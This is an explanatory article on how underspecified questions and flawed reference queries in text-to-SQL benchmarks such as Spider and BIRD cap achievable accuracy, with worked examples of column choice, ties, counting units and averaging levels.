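# Ambiguous benchmark questions and the limit they set on accuracy

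## How a text-to-SQL benchmark marks an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to score and compare AI models. Many benchmark questions have more than one reasonable reading, but the key gives only one answer. A model that picks another valid reading is marked wrong, so a perfect score can be out of reach for a model that sees only the question. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Text-to-SQL is meant to let people who don't know SQL get answers from a database.

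*Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (Pourreza and Rafiei, 2023) gives an example from a database of cars. The question asks for the id and name of the car makers that have more than 3 models. The text-to-SQL model's query finds the right makers and returns their full names, such as "Ford Motor Company". The benchmark's reference query, the one SQL query it supplies as the right answer, finds the same makers but returns their short names, such as "Ford". The question doesn't specify which kind of name to return. A human evaluator accepts both queries, but the benchmark's rules count the model's answer as wrong.

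### Tables and queries

A database keeps its information in tables. A table has named columns, and each row describes one thing, in this case one company. Here are three rows of a table called car_makers:

| Id | Maker | FullName | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amc | American Motor Company | 1 |
| 2 | Ford | Ford Motor Company | 1 |
| 3 | Toyota | Toyota | 2 |

The first row is from the real database and appears as a sample in *MTSQL-R1* (2025), a paper on training models to write SQL during a conversation. The other two rows have simplified entries for illustration. In the Country column, 1 stands for the USA.

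Two of these columns, Maker and FullName, hold what an ordinary speaker would call the maker's name. *CARS DATASET* (Dekhtyar, 2007), the notes to a teaching dataset with the same tables and columns, describes Maker as a "short nickname" and FullName as the full name.

A SQL query is an instruction to fetch something from the tables. A short one looks like this:

`SELECT FullName FROM car_makers WHERE Country = 1`

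SELECT names the column to return, FROM names the table, and WHERE gives a condition that a row must meet. On the three rows above, the result is "American Motor Company" and "Ford Motor Company". With Maker in place of FullName, the result is "amc" and "Ford".

The question about makers with more than 3 models needs a second table, because car_makers doesn't list models. That table, model_list, has one row per model and a column for the Id of the company that makes it. (Confusingly, this column is also called Maker.) A join pairs rows from two tables that share a value, here the company's Id. A query can then count each maker's models, drop every maker with 3 or fewer, and return an id and a name for the rest. The two queries in the Ford example return the same makers and differ only in which column they take the name from.

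### Two marking rules

Spider, the benchmark that did most to shape the field, first marked answers by comparing the text of the model's query with that of a reference query. Yu, Zhang and colleagues describe the rule, called exact set match, in *Spider* (2018). A script splits each query into clauses (SELECT, WHERE and so on) and breaks each clause into pieces. The answer counts as correct only if the two queries have the same set of pieces in every clause. Because sets have no order, a model may list its columns in any order. Spider's version also ignores the values in conditions, so a query about country 2 would match a reference about country 1.

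In the Ford example, the model's SELECT clause contains Id and FullName, and the reference's contains Id and Maker. The answer fails because one column differs.

Exact set match also rejects some clearly correct answers, because SQL often has several ways to write the same request. For example, a query can find the latest date by asking for the maximum, or by sorting the dates from latest to earliest and taking the first. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) examined the answers of 21 systems to Spider's questions. They put the rate of wrongful rejections under exact set match at 2.6% on average, and at 8.1% for the worst-affected system.

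Execution accuracy avoids that problem by ignoring how a query looks. A script runs both queries and compares what comes back. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, the paper that introduced the BIRD benchmark, define the score in a formula. Suppose there are N questions, and on question n the reference query returns the result Vₙ and the model's query returns Wₙ. Then

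execution accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Vₙ = Wₙ]

where the bracket contributes 1 if the two results are identical and 0 if they are not. It is simply the share of questions on which the results agree. With the ids from the table above, the reference returns the row (2, Ford) and the model returns the row (2, Ford Motor Company). The results differ, the bracket contributes 0, and the answer fails this rule too.

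Whoever writes the marking script decides how strictly to define "identical". BIRD's script treats each result as a set of rows, so neither the order of the rows nor any repeats affect the mark. Li and colleagues chose this because their annotators could not agree on when a query should remove repeats. Some thought a list of cities should always contain each city once, while others wanted that only when the question asked for "different" cities. The looser comparison occasionally accepts a wrong answer when a question requires a certain order, but they put such questions at under 1% of BIRD. A marking script can therefore accommodate some disagreements about what a question means. The disagreement about names is harder to accommodate, because comparing two strings cannot reveal that "Ford" and "Ford Motor Company" are the same company, or that the question allows either name.

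### Why more databases do not help

Execution accuracy can also pass wrong queries. Suppose a question asks for makers with "more than 3 models" and a system writes a query for "at least 3 models". If no maker in the database has exactly 3, the wrong query returns the right rows and passes. Zhong and colleagues found that marking on Spider's original databases alone gave scores about 6.5 points too high on average across the 21 systems, and 11 points too high on the most complex questions.

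Their remedy was to run the two queries on many databases. A correct query should agree with the reference query on every possible database, but no algorithm can check that in general, so they looked for a small collection of databases that would catch most wrong queries. A program first makes altered copies of the reference query, 94 on average, each with a single change, such as replacing ">" with "≥", swapping one column for another, or removing a condition. It then generates up to 1,000 random databases with the same tables and columns as the original. It keeps a database only if the reference query and some altered copy give different results on it but gave the same results on every database already kept. This leaves about 42 databases per question.

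The original databases failed to distinguish 5% of the altered copies from the reference query. With the random databases, that share fell to less than 1%. An answer now passes only if it returns the same result as the reference query on every database in the collection. Pourreza and Rafiei note that on Spider, "execution accuracy" has come to mean this stricter test.

The Ford answer still fails under the stricter test. An answer must match on every database, so adding databases can only make more answers fail, and the Ford answer had already failed on the original.

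Testing on extra databases can cause a valid interpretation to be marked wrong. A valid interpretation is one reasonable reading of a question, exact enough to fix a single result on the database. Suppose that, in one database, Toyota is the only maker with more than 3 models. Its short and full names are the same in the table above, so both queries return the same row and the full-name answer passes. The random databases fill the two columns with unrelated text, so the full-name answer fails there. The method deliberately selects databases that expose changes such as swapping one column for another. This is right when the other column is wrong, but when both columns fit the question, it penalises a correct answer more reliably than a single database would.

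Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their test can reject acceptable answers. If a user asks who the oldest person is, a system might reasonably return a list of names and ages with the oldest first, but the test would reject that list if the reference query returns only one name. Zhong and colleagues mention using several reference queries per question as a possible solution.

### Spider and BIRD

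Most of the evidence on ambiguous text-to-SQL questions comes from two benchmarks, Spider and BIRD. Yu and colleagues built Spider at Yale, and Li and colleagues built BIRD five years later with larger and messier databases.

| | Spider (2018) | BIRD (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10,181 | 12,751 |
| Databases | 200 | 95 |
| Who wrote the questions | 11 computer science students | 11 native English speakers |
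| Who wrote the reference queries | the same students | a separate team of database engineers and students |
| Hints with the questions | none | "evidence" sentences |
| Public development set | 1,034 questions on 20 databases | 1,534 questions on 11 databases |
| Hidden test set | 40 databases | 1,789 questions on 15 databases |

The students who worked on Spider wrote each question together with its query. A second annotator then checked that the question was clear, native speakers corrected the English, and the most experienced annotator made the final decision in doubtful cases. *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks* (Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig, 2026) points out that people who already have the SQL in mind tend to write questions that resemble SQL. Such questions ought to be less ambiguous than those from people who know nothing about the tables.

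Yu and colleagues also explicitly prohibited ambiguous questions, such as "What is the most popular class at University X?", where "popular" could mean highly rated or taken by many students. The students writing the questions were to ask instead for the class with the largest number of students. A question also had to specify what to return, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a class id would do in place of a class name. Yu and colleagues reasoned that a system that works with one database can learn such defaults from past examples, but that defaults vary by subject and by person. The Ford question specifies an id and a name, as the rule requires, but the table has two columns of names.

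For BIRD, one team wrote questions with the help of descriptions of each database, and another team wrote the queries. Two members of the second team each wrote a query for the same question without discussing it. If the two queries returned different results, the annotators and a group of experts talked until they agreed. For each question, the experts then picked one query as the reference. This process catches slips well, since two skilled people seldom make the same mistake. But it treats a disagreement about what the question means in the same way as a mistake, by settling on one query, and the benchmark marks answers against that query alone.

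BIRD's other addition is its "evidence" hints, short sentences with outside knowledge that a system needs to connect the question to the data. A hint might give the formula for a percentage, or the fact that a basketball database records a center as "pos = C". On the hidden test set, GPT-4, the strongest general model that Li and colleagues tried, scored 34.9% without the hints and 54.9% with them. The human annotators, who had training in SQL, improved by a similar amount, from 72.4% to 93.0%. The hints cover calculations, specialist knowledge, synonyms and the meaning of stored values, but none of these categories deals specifically with the choice between two columns that both fit.

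Both benchmarks publish a training set, which models can learn from, and a development set, which developers can use to test their systems. Anyone can read the development questions beside their reference queries. The organisers keep the test set private so that models cannot have seen it in training, and BIRD's organisers built new databases for theirs. Official scores come from this hidden set and appear on a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the questions that decide the ranking. Pourreza and Rafiei, who re-marked failed answers by hand, had only the public sets to work with.

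The best execution accuracy on Spider's leaderboard rose from 53.5% in May 2020 to 85.3% in March 2023, and Dörschner and colleagues report about 80% for the top system on BIRD in 2026. With accuracy this high, it matters a good deal whether the remaining failures are mistakes or answers like the one about Ford.

The two marking rules are still the usual measures of correctness. *NL2SQLBench* (Hou, Pei and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the primary metrics of current benchmarks, along with a score for how efficiently a query runs. It writes the task as S = f(Q, D), where S is the query produced from a question Q and a database D. Execution accuracy accepts different queries that return the same result, but it compares each answer with a single reference result, and so assumes that each question has exactly one right result on its database.

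## What makes a question underspecified

A question is underspecified when its wording and context fit two or more interpretations that give different results. The context includes the tables, any descriptions of their columns and, in BIRD, the evidence hints. An open choice is a point that the question leaves unsettled, such as which kind of name to return in the Ford question. Most researchers call underspecified questions "ambiguous".

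### Counting the acceptable queries

The definition that later work has adapted comes from Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues (2024), in *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!*. They consider a database D and the set Q of all SQL queries that someone could write for it, counting equivalent queries only once. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result whatever the tables contain. A function f takes a question s and gives the set of queries in Q that would answer it acceptably, or the symbol φ if the database cannot answer it. The question is ambiguous if

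|f(s)| ≥ 2

that is, if at least two non-equivalent queries are acceptable.

One of their examples is "Where is the most dangerous area?", from the KaggleDBQA benchmark. The table has two columns for places, Location and LSOA (Lower Layer Super Output Area, a British statistical district). One query can find the most dangerous Location and another the most dangerous LSOA. The question doesn't specify which column to use, so f(s) has at least two members.

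*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous questions, changed the test for whether two queries differ, counting them as different only if they return different results on the database's current contents. It also excludes uncertainty about the output format, such as whether an extra column is acceptable, and problems with the data, such as missing values, because it was designed to study ambiguity in language. A study of benchmark scores has to include those cases, because an unlucky guess about the format can lose a mark just as an unlucky guess about the meaning can.

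Neither definition explains how to decide whether a query is acceptable. The function f simply supplies the answer. Floratou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people differ about which query matches a question, and leave this disagreement for future work.

### Giving each query a probability

Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, include disagreement about the right query in their definition. They write p(y|x) for the probability that y is the right SQL query given x, a question together with a description of the tables. If the most probable query has a probability below 1, even the best possible guess is sometimes wrong.

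Describing interpretations requires adding together the probabilities of equivalent queries. Suppose half of all SQL writers find the latest date with a maximum and half with a sort. No single query then has a probability above 0.5, even though everyone agrees on what the question means. A question is underspecified if, after this addition, its probability is spread over several interpretations instead of all being on one, as it is for a clear question.

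Assigning probabilities to interpretations also distinguishes cases that counting them does not. If people split evenly between two interpretations of a question, |f(s)| = 2, but |f(s)| might also be 2 when 19 people in 20 read the question the same way. Renggli and colleagues call a question "ambiguous" only if it has several equally likely interpretations, which is a stricter standard than that of Floratou and colleagues.

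On the probabilistic view, a benchmark's single reference query can be an incomplete or an inaccurate label (an entry in the answer key). It is incomplete if it is valid but leaves out other equally likely queries, and inaccurate if it matches none of the most probable ones. Renggli and colleagues illustrate incompleteness with the request "List the names of all the people", for a table with separate columns for first and last names. A query could return the first names, both columns, or the two names joined into one string. Any one of these would be incomplete as the only reference.

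Their example of an inaccurate label is for a Spider question about the total value of the boxes in the warehouse with the largest capacity. The reference query adds up the boxes in every warehouse, because SQL computes the sum before applying the instruction meant to select the largest one. That total doesn't answer the question under any reasonable reading. The query therefore has to be replaced, whereas an incomplete label needs other queries added to it. An inaccurate label can also reward a model for making the same mistake as the annotator.

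### Five other problems that look similar

When a model's answer fails, the score doesn't reveal why. Underspecification is one possible reason, and it is easy to confuse with five others.

Two SQL queries have the same meaning if they return the same results on every possible database that obeys the rules of the real one. The way to test this is to look for such a database on which their results differ. If no two pilots can share a name, for example, then counting pilots and counting different names are the same request. When two queries do differ in meaning, the question is underspecified only if both meanings fit its words. "More than 3" and "at least 3" give different results, but a question that contains one of these phrases can't be read as the other.

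A question has a **reference error** when its reference query, put into plain words, is something nobody could have meant by the question. The query about warehouses clearly fails this test. A subtler case from Renggli and colleagues is a Spider question that asks for the titles of books whose sale price equals the lowest across all books. The reference query returns a single title even if several books share the lowest price. That would be a defensible answer to "What is the cheapest book?", but this question explicitly covers ties.

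A question is **unanswerable** if no query on the database would answer it. If the tables contain no email addresses, no query can find John Doe's. In the notation above, f(s) = φ, so the question has no interpretations instead of several. Partial mismatches are harder to notice. Floratou and colleagues describe a table of singers with a column for cause of death and a "year" column for the year of the singer's first album. If asked how many singers died of covid in 2021, a model is likely to use "year" as the year of death. The query runs and returns a number, but no column holds the year of death.

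**Vagueness without distinct readings.** Some phrases are vague but have no short list of possible interpretations. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example "high transaction amount" in *ARCS*, a benchmark for systems that clarify questions with the user. Any number could be the threshold, and none stands out. Their interface therefore offers the user a slider for such phrases and a multiple-choice list for phrases with a few distinct meanings. "High transaction amount" is also ambiguous by the formal definition, since every threshold gives an exact query. But it needs a different repair in a benchmark, because the question only lacks a number, which one of BIRD's hints could supply.

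Saparina and Lapata, confusingly, use "vagueness" for a general word that covers several specific things. In their example "Who issued CD Special?", the answer could be a bank, a branch or both. The question is underspecified because it has these three distinct interpretations.

A model can misread a question that is clear. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tests for this in two steps. The model first receives the original question and, separately, an exact description of the reference query in words, which a program generates from the SQL. If it fails on the description, it cannot write the query, and the question's wording is not the cause. If it succeeds only with the description, something about the original wording led it to a different interpretation. The wording could still have been clear, so two other models then judge whether it fits each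 interpretation.

The second step can also show that a reference is wrong. One BIRD question asks for the number of molecules "with double bonded oxygen". Both judges accepted only molecules whose oxygen atom is part of the double bond. The reference counts every molecule that has an oxygen atom and a double bond anywhere, so a model that reads the question correctly can appear to have misread it.

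### Three hard cases

#### Does "grades 1 through 12" include kindergarten?

A BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most enrollees from grades 1 through 12. Its hint reads "Grades 1 through 12 means K-12", and the reference query ranks the schools by a column called "Enrollment (K-12)". In American usage, K-12 also includes kindergarten, the year before grade 1. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) classifies this as a domain-knowledge error and lists two more BIRD questions with the same mistake.

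The question contains the words "grades 1 through 12", which exclude kindergarten on any ordinary reading. The hint is therefore wrong, even though people use "K-12" loosely for the whole of school, and the reference query repeats the hint's error.

It affects scores differently from an open choice, because the hint identifies the column the benchmark counts as correct. A model that follows the hint can get the mark, while one that relies on its own knowledge of American schools may lose it. If the database has no enrolment figure that excludes kindergarten, the question is also unanswerable when read strictly, and the K-12 column is only the nearest substitute.

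#### Does "between" include the ends?

In English, "between 10 and 20" may or may not include 10 and 20, but SQL's BETWEEN always includes them. Xu and colleagues found that the reference query includes both ends for 254 of the 255 BIRD and Spider questions that contain the word "between" and no other clue about the ends. They therefore rejected all 17 of their own test items that relied on "between" excluding the ends of a date range.

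That seems right for a benchmark. The wording allows two interpretations, but a convention this strong leaves almost no doubt about which one the question writer meant. However, the count only shows how people who write SQL treat the word, so the choice may be more open in ordinary use among people who have never seen SQL.

The convention matters only when the question doesn't specify whether a range includes its ends. Jin and Zhu found BIRD questions that ask for values strictly inside a range but have reference queries that wrongly use BETWEEN, which includes both ends. They also found four questions in Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider, where the reference query is meant to include both ends of a date range but leaves out most of the last day. The query converts the last date into a time, which the database sets to midnight at the start of that day, so it misses everything later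 that day.

#### What if two readings agree today?

The question "What is the first name of the oldest person?", from Renggli and colleagues, can be translated into more than one query. One query returns the first name of everyone whose age equals the maximum. Another sorts people from oldest to youngest and returns the first name in the top row. Both queries return the same name when the table has a single oldest person, but their results differ when several people tie for oldest.

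Under Floratou and colleagues' definition, the question is ambiguous from the start, because the queries differ on some possible database. Under Saparina and Lapata's, it becomes ambiguous when the tie occurs. If a benchmark marks answers on one fixed database, a model can lose marks to ambiguity only when the interpretations give different answers on that database, which happens for a minority of ambiguous questions. Xu and colleagues examined 664 questions from BIRD's development set that leave a choice open, and compared each reference query with a query for a second interpretation. The two queries gave different answers for 156 of the questions, or 23%.

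The broader definition suits Spider's stricter test, since one of the test's random databases may well contain a tie. It also suits anyone whose database will grow, since new data could create a tie.

Correcting a benchmark can make a previously harmless ambiguity affect the answer. Jin and Zhu sometimes add rows to a database so that a wrong query no longer passes by luck. One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, and its reference query sorts lap times as text. They inserted a lap of 11 minutes, which the query fails to identify as the slowest because text sorting places "11" before "2". They also rewrote the question to make clear which races it covers and that it wants the driver's id. Without that kind of rewriting, new rows could cause different readings of a question to produce different answers.

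### Who decides what is reasonable?

A reader who tries hard enough can find a second meaning in almost any sentence. "The oldest person", for example, might mean the person who has been in the database longest. A critic could therefore object that these definitions depend entirely on what counts as "reasonable", and that a determined researcher could find as many underspecified questions as they liked.

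Models behave much as this objection predicts when told to look for ambiguity. Hu and colleagues asked 23 models to list every ambiguous phrase in a question with all its interpretations, and compared the lists with their own annotations. GPT-5 at its medium setting found everything in the annotations in 59% of tasks, but in each of those tasks it also listed something the annotations did not include. The newer GPT-6 Sol found everything in 41% of tasks and matched the annotations exactly in 9%. One model treated "created pull requests" as ambiguous, although the database has an action called "opened" that plainly matches it.

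The instructions seem to matter, though. Xu and colleagues asked four models to answer questions and to mention any important assumption the question left open. When the wording settled the choice being tested, each model called it open in at most one of 204 responses.

Three teams have measured how much independent judges agree. Cohen's κ in the table measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

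| Judges | What they judged | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (Floratou and colleagues) | whether each of 272 KaggleDBQA questions is ambiguous | about 62% | about 0 |
| GPT-4 and people (Floratou and colleagues) | the same | 65% | not given |
| GPT-3.5 and people (Floratou and colleagues) | the same | 44% | not given |
| Two PhD students (Zhou and colleagues) | whether the reference is correct for each of 298 BIRD questions | 86% | 0.73 |
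| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (Xu and colleagues) | why a model failed a question | 53% | 0.44 |

The 62% agreement between the two people is about what chance would produce. Floratou and colleagues counted a question as ambiguous if either person marked it, which gave 112 questions, or 41% of the benchmark. If the two people disagreed on 38% of the 272 questions, or about 103, then both marked only about 9 of the same questions. Two people who each marked 60 questions at random would have about 13 in common. The same counts give the κ of about 0 in the table.

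This evidence suggests that people who look for ambiguity independently hardly agree on where it is. The share of ambiguous questions in KaggleDBQA is 41% if one annotator's mark is enough and about 3% if both must agree. GPT-4's result is no more reassuring, because a model that called every question clear would have agreed with the combined human labels 59% of the time.

Judges agreed much more when they had a specific query to assess. In *SALUS*, a study of benchmark errors, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) had two PhD students independently judge whether each reference query correctly answers its question, which is easier than thinking of a second interpretation unaided. The comparison is imperfect because the students were also judging ordinary mistakes, and more than a third of the sample were queries that BIRD's own team had since corrected. Still, it suggests that people judge whether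 an interpretation is "reasonable" less arbitrarily when someone has written it out.

Researchers agree less about how to classify a fault than about whether one exists. Zhou and colleagues attribute 14 of 166 faulty BIRD questions, or 8%, to ambiguity. Jin and Zhu find ambiguity in 78 of 263, or 30%, partly because they allow several faults per question and count unclear output formats as ambiguity.

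Researchers disagree about how to treat ties. Xu and colleagues treat a tie for "the tallest superhero" as an open choice. Renggli and colleagues say such questions falsely assume a single winner, and group them with unanswerable questions. Hu and colleagues think each dataset should have one written convention for ties that is given to every model, because otherwise nearly every question would count as ambiguous.

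Looking at what question writers actually do can make "reasonable" less a matter of taste. Two of the three members of Xu's team reviewed 307 of their test items without seeing the models' answers and kept an item only if a reasonable analyst could mean either interpretation, which left 232. They then dropped every type of choice for which fewer than 1% of the relevant BIRD and Spider references take the less common side, which left 204. This second filter counts an interpretation only if real annotators have adopted it, so it doesn't depend on anyone's imagination.

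The objection weakens further when we consider how likely each interpretation is. If one in a hundred people who ask a question mean something unusual by it, a model that always takes the usual interpretation will be wrong about 1% of the time on such questions. Counting unusual interpretations as reasonable can therefore make many more questions underspecified while barely reducing the highest expected score a model can achieve. Questions reduce that score most when the people asking them are closely divided in what they mean.

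## The choices that questions leave open

Questions across text-to-SQL benchmarks leave the same few choices open. Some of these choices affect only the form of an answer, while others can change a count by a factor of forty.

### Which column does a word refer to?

A BIRD question about Californian schools begins "Name schools in Riverside". Riverside is the name of a city, a county and a school district, and the database has a column for each. Xu and colleagues found that searching for Riverside in the district column returns 6 rows, while the city column returns 7 and the county column 60. This is a column choice, in which the question leaves open which database column a word refers to.

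The competing columns can be in different tables. Another BIRD question asks for a "doctor's diagnosis", and Jin and Zhu point out that the medical database has a Diagnosis column in both its patient table and its examination table. In the Formula 1 database, a driver's "points" could be the points from a single race, in the results table, or the running total for the season, in the standings table. Even a number can be unclear. The question "What year was account owner number 130 born?" could refer to account 130 or to client 130.

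Sometimes a question makes clear which columns to use but not how to join the tables. One Spider question asks for the name and colour of "the ordered items which have been shipped". The reference query looks for each item in a list of shipped items. A second query checks only whether the item's order has a shipment, so it can include items that did not go out with the rest of the order. Renggli and colleagues found that the two queries give different results on Spider's database.

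One question can leave several choices open. Hu and colleagues give the example "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995." The revenue can be before or after discounts, and with or without returned items. The nation can be the customer's or the supplier's. The year can refer to any of four dates, from when the order was placed to when the goods were received. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations, each with its own query.

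### What form should the answer take?

In BIRD's question about the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, the word "who" suggests a name, but the reference query returns the driver's ID number. A question about the lap time would leave a similar choice, because the table stores each time in two formats. The 11-minute lap that Jin and Zhu added to the database is "11:00.365" in one column and 660365, in milliseconds, in another.

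When the answer is a name, the question may also leave open the naming granularity, or how full or specific the name should be ("Ford" or "Ford Motor Company"). When the answer is a percentage, a quarter can be written as 25 or 0.25. Several of BIRD's hints give formulas that multiply by 100, but Hu and colleagues, who took five of their six databases from BIRD, tell models not to.

A question can also leave unclear which columns to return. "Find boats reserved by Sailor with id 1", from Spider, could be a request for the boats' ids, their names or everything in the table about them. Renggli and colleagues show that the references follow no consistent rule about extra information. The reference for a question about the name and location of the oldest painting also returns the year, but the reference for a question about which state has the most students returns the state without the number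 of students.

In Spider 2.0, Jin and Zhu found seven questions whose reference queries strip quotation marks from the text they return. The questions don't mention this step, so a model has almost no chance of guessing it, and an answer that keeps the quotation marks fails.

A person reading the answers would hardly care about most of these differences, but models lose many marks because of them. When Xu and colleagues collected failures on BIRD and Spider, they found 57 in which the question could be read in more than one way. In another 51, the two answers differed only in format and both were acceptable.

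### Ties

One question in BIRD is "Who is the tallest superhero?", and two heroes in the database share the greatest height. The reference query returns one of them, while a query for every hero of that height returns both. The gap is larger for a question about the trading cards with the highest "converted mana cost" in a set called Coldsnap. The reference query returns 1 card, while a query for every card with the highest value returns 12. The single answer is harder to defend here than in the superhero question because the question uses the plural "cards".

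A model can be marked wrong even if it correctly predicts that the benchmark's answer has one row. When several rows tie for first place, a query that sorts the rows and takes the top one returns an arbitrary member of the tie. Two queries that each select one tallest hero can therefore return different heroes.

Lists such as a top ten have the same problem when items tie at the cut-off. In one test question, Xu and colleagues ask for the 10 films with the most copies in a rental shop's inventory. A query could return only 10 films, or all 72 that have at least as many copies as the film in tenth place.

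Pourreza and Rafiei found that ties could affect 321 reference queries in BIRD's development set (21%) and 234 in Spider's (23%). Most of these take the top row, but 51 of the Spider queries divide rows into groups and return a column that can vary within a group. One such query should match countries with their languages, but it returns a single arbitrary language for each country. Some database systems, such as Oracle, reject these queries, while SQLite, whose rules the benchmarks follow, runs them. An arbitrary language is not a sensible answer, so this looks more like a reference error than an open choice.

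### What to count

One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with partner bank AB. The reference query joins the accounts to their transactions and counts the rows, so it counts an account with 40 matching transactions 40 times. This gives 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. Xu and colleagues found that the choice of counting unit often changes a BIRD answer by more than half its value.

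Xu and colleagues treat whether to remove repeats from a count as an open choice, but Jin and Zhu usually classify a count that includes them as an error in the reference. The North Bohemia question asks for accounts, but 2,260 is a number of transactions, so Jin and Zhu's view seems right there. Xu and colleagues' own collection also supports that view, since the two models that reviewed it classified the counting unit as clear from the wording in 27 of 34 cases.

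Other questions are more convincingly ambiguous about what to count. One question in BIRD is "What is the least common element of all carcinogenic molecules?" The least common element could be the one found in the fewest molecules or the one with the fewest atoms across all the molecules. These can be different elements if one of them occurs in few molecules but has many atoms in each.

### Averages at different levels

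Xu and colleagues also wrote a question about the "average rental price per day" of films in one of Spider's databases. Suppose there are two films, one that costs $6 for two days and one that costs $6 for six days. One way to answer is to find each film's daily price and then average the two:

($6/2 + $6/6) / 2 = ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00

Another is to divide the average price by the average number of days:

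$6 / ((2 + 6) / 2) = $6 / 4 = $1.50

The first method gives each film equal weight, and the second gives each day equal weight. The film with the lower daily price accounts for six of the eight days, so the second average is lower. More generally, if film i costs pᵢ for dᵢ days, the first method takes the plain average of the daily prices pᵢ/dᵢ. The second computes Σpᵢ / Σdᵢ, which is the average of those prices weighted by dᵢ. The two agree if every film has the same rental period. The second is lower when longer rentals tend to cost less per day.

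Either could be what someone wants. A customer choosing a film at random might prefer the first, while a shop estimating its income from each day of rental would need the second. On the real database, the choice reverses the order of some film ratings:

| Film rating | Average of daily prices | Average price ÷ average days |
|---|---|---|
| G | $0.668 | $0.597 |
| PG | $0.642 | $0.600 |
| R | $0.662 | $0.616 |

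G films are the most expensive of these three groups by the first method and the cheapest by the second.

BIRD has a similar question: "Which active district has the highest average score in Reading?" The database stores an average score for each school. One query finds the school with the highest average and returns its district, while another averages the scores of all the schools in each district. The first query could return a district with one excellent school and several weak ones, even if the district's overall average is low.

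This kind of choice has also affected published research. Xu and colleagues cite an influential study of public debt that averaged economic growth within each country before averaging across countries. One year of data from New Zealand therefore counted as much as decades from another country. With corrected data and equal weight for every year, growth in high-debt countries averaged 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%.

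### Missing values and duplicates

A Spider question asks for the sculptures that are not in gallery 226. The reference query returns nothing, although Renggli and colleagues found one sculpture with no recorded location. The query omits this sculpture because, in SQL, comparing a missing value with "Gallery 226" gives neither true nor false, and a condition keeps only the rows for which it is true. A query that explicitly includes missing locations returns the sculpture. Both results are reasonable, since the sculpture might or might not be in the gallery.

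A similar choice arises when a row in one table has no match in another. Another Spider question asks for all template ids and the number of documents that use each template. A template that no document uses could appear with a count of 0 or not at all.

Sometimes there is only one sensible way to handle missing values. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) checked about 2,500 questions from BIRD's training set and corrected errors in 61% of them. One question asks for the range of basketball players' body mass index (BMI), which depends on weight and height. The original reference included players whose measurements were missing, while the corrected one keeps only weights and heights above zero. Nobody would want the range to start at a BMI of zero, so the original is a reference error.

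A question can leave open whether a list should repeat a value. In one Spider database, the reference for a question about customers who bought apple tarts removes repeated names. The reference for a question about the last names of customers who visited more than 10 times keeps them, so two customers called Smith would both be listed. Neither question says whether to remove repeats. BIRD's marking script ignores repeated rows, so the choice doesn't affect the score for a plain list, but repeats still affect a count, a sum or an average.

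### Conditions with two meanings

The wording of a condition can be ambiguous. A Spider question asks for countries with a greater surface area than "any country in Europe", which could mean larger than at least one European country or larger than all of them. A BIRD question asks how much a client paid for all transactions in 1998, which could cover every transaction on the client's accounts or only the outgoing ones.

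### How researchers classify the choices

Pourreza and Rafiei divide the correct answers that fail into those that involve ties, those where several columns fit a word in the question, and those that rest on wrong assumptions about what the database contains. The last group includes queries that assume every pet in a table is a dog, or that no two people share a name. These are often mistakes that don't show up in the current data.

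Renggli and colleagues sort ambiguities into four categories by the part of the SQL query they affect: whether to remove duplicates, which columns to return, how to filter rows, and which tables and columns hold the data. Hu and colleagues sort ambiguous phrases into eight types, based on whether the ambiguity comes from the meaning of words or the structure of the sentence, and whether it affects a column, a table, a value or a computation. Their scheme also shows that ambiguity depends on the database as well as the wording. For example, "New York" could mean a city or a state, but it is unambiguous if the database only records cities.

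Xu and colleagues use 14 types based on the decision an analyst has to make, such as what to count. Their types match the examples above most closely but exclude differences in format.

The main disagreement is about which cases are ambiguous at all:

| Choice | Renggli and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Zhu and Choi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which column | ambiguity | ambiguity | open choice | unclear question |
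| Name or ID | ambiguity | fixed convention | format only | unclear question |
| One tied row or all | false assumption in the question | fixed convention | open choice | reference error |
| Repeats in a count | ambiguity | no specific rule | open choice | reference error |
| Missing values | ambiguity | no specific rule | open choice | reference error |

All four groups agree that column choice is a problem with the question. They disagree most about ties. The original reference query for "Name the movies with the most ratings" returned one film. Zhu and Choi rewrote it to return every film that ties for first place, which suits the plural "movies". Applying the same correction to "Who is the tallest superhero?" would only replace one valid interpretation with another, because a model that returned just one of the two tied heroes would then be marked wrong instead of a model that returned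 both.

Hu and colleagues avoid this by instructing models, in a written list of conventions, to return all ties and to prefer names to IDs. BIRD and Spider have no such general list, so their questions about ties still have two reasonable answers unless the wording or a hint specifies which one is wanted.

A person's age is another borderline case. Xu and colleagues treat the calculation as open in a BIRD question about bank clients, where one query subtracts the birth year from the current year and another counts completed years. Jin and Zhu call the subtraction an error in BIRD's medical questions, even though the hints specify it, because health statistics use completed years. By that standard, the hints are wrong but still usable, like the one about K-12.

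### Which choices can code find?

Ties are the easiest to find because they leave a visible pattern in the reference query. Renggli and colleagues searched Spider's test set for queries that sort rows and keep the first few, and found 335, about 15% of the set. They then read a random sample and found that very few of the questions specified how to handle ties.

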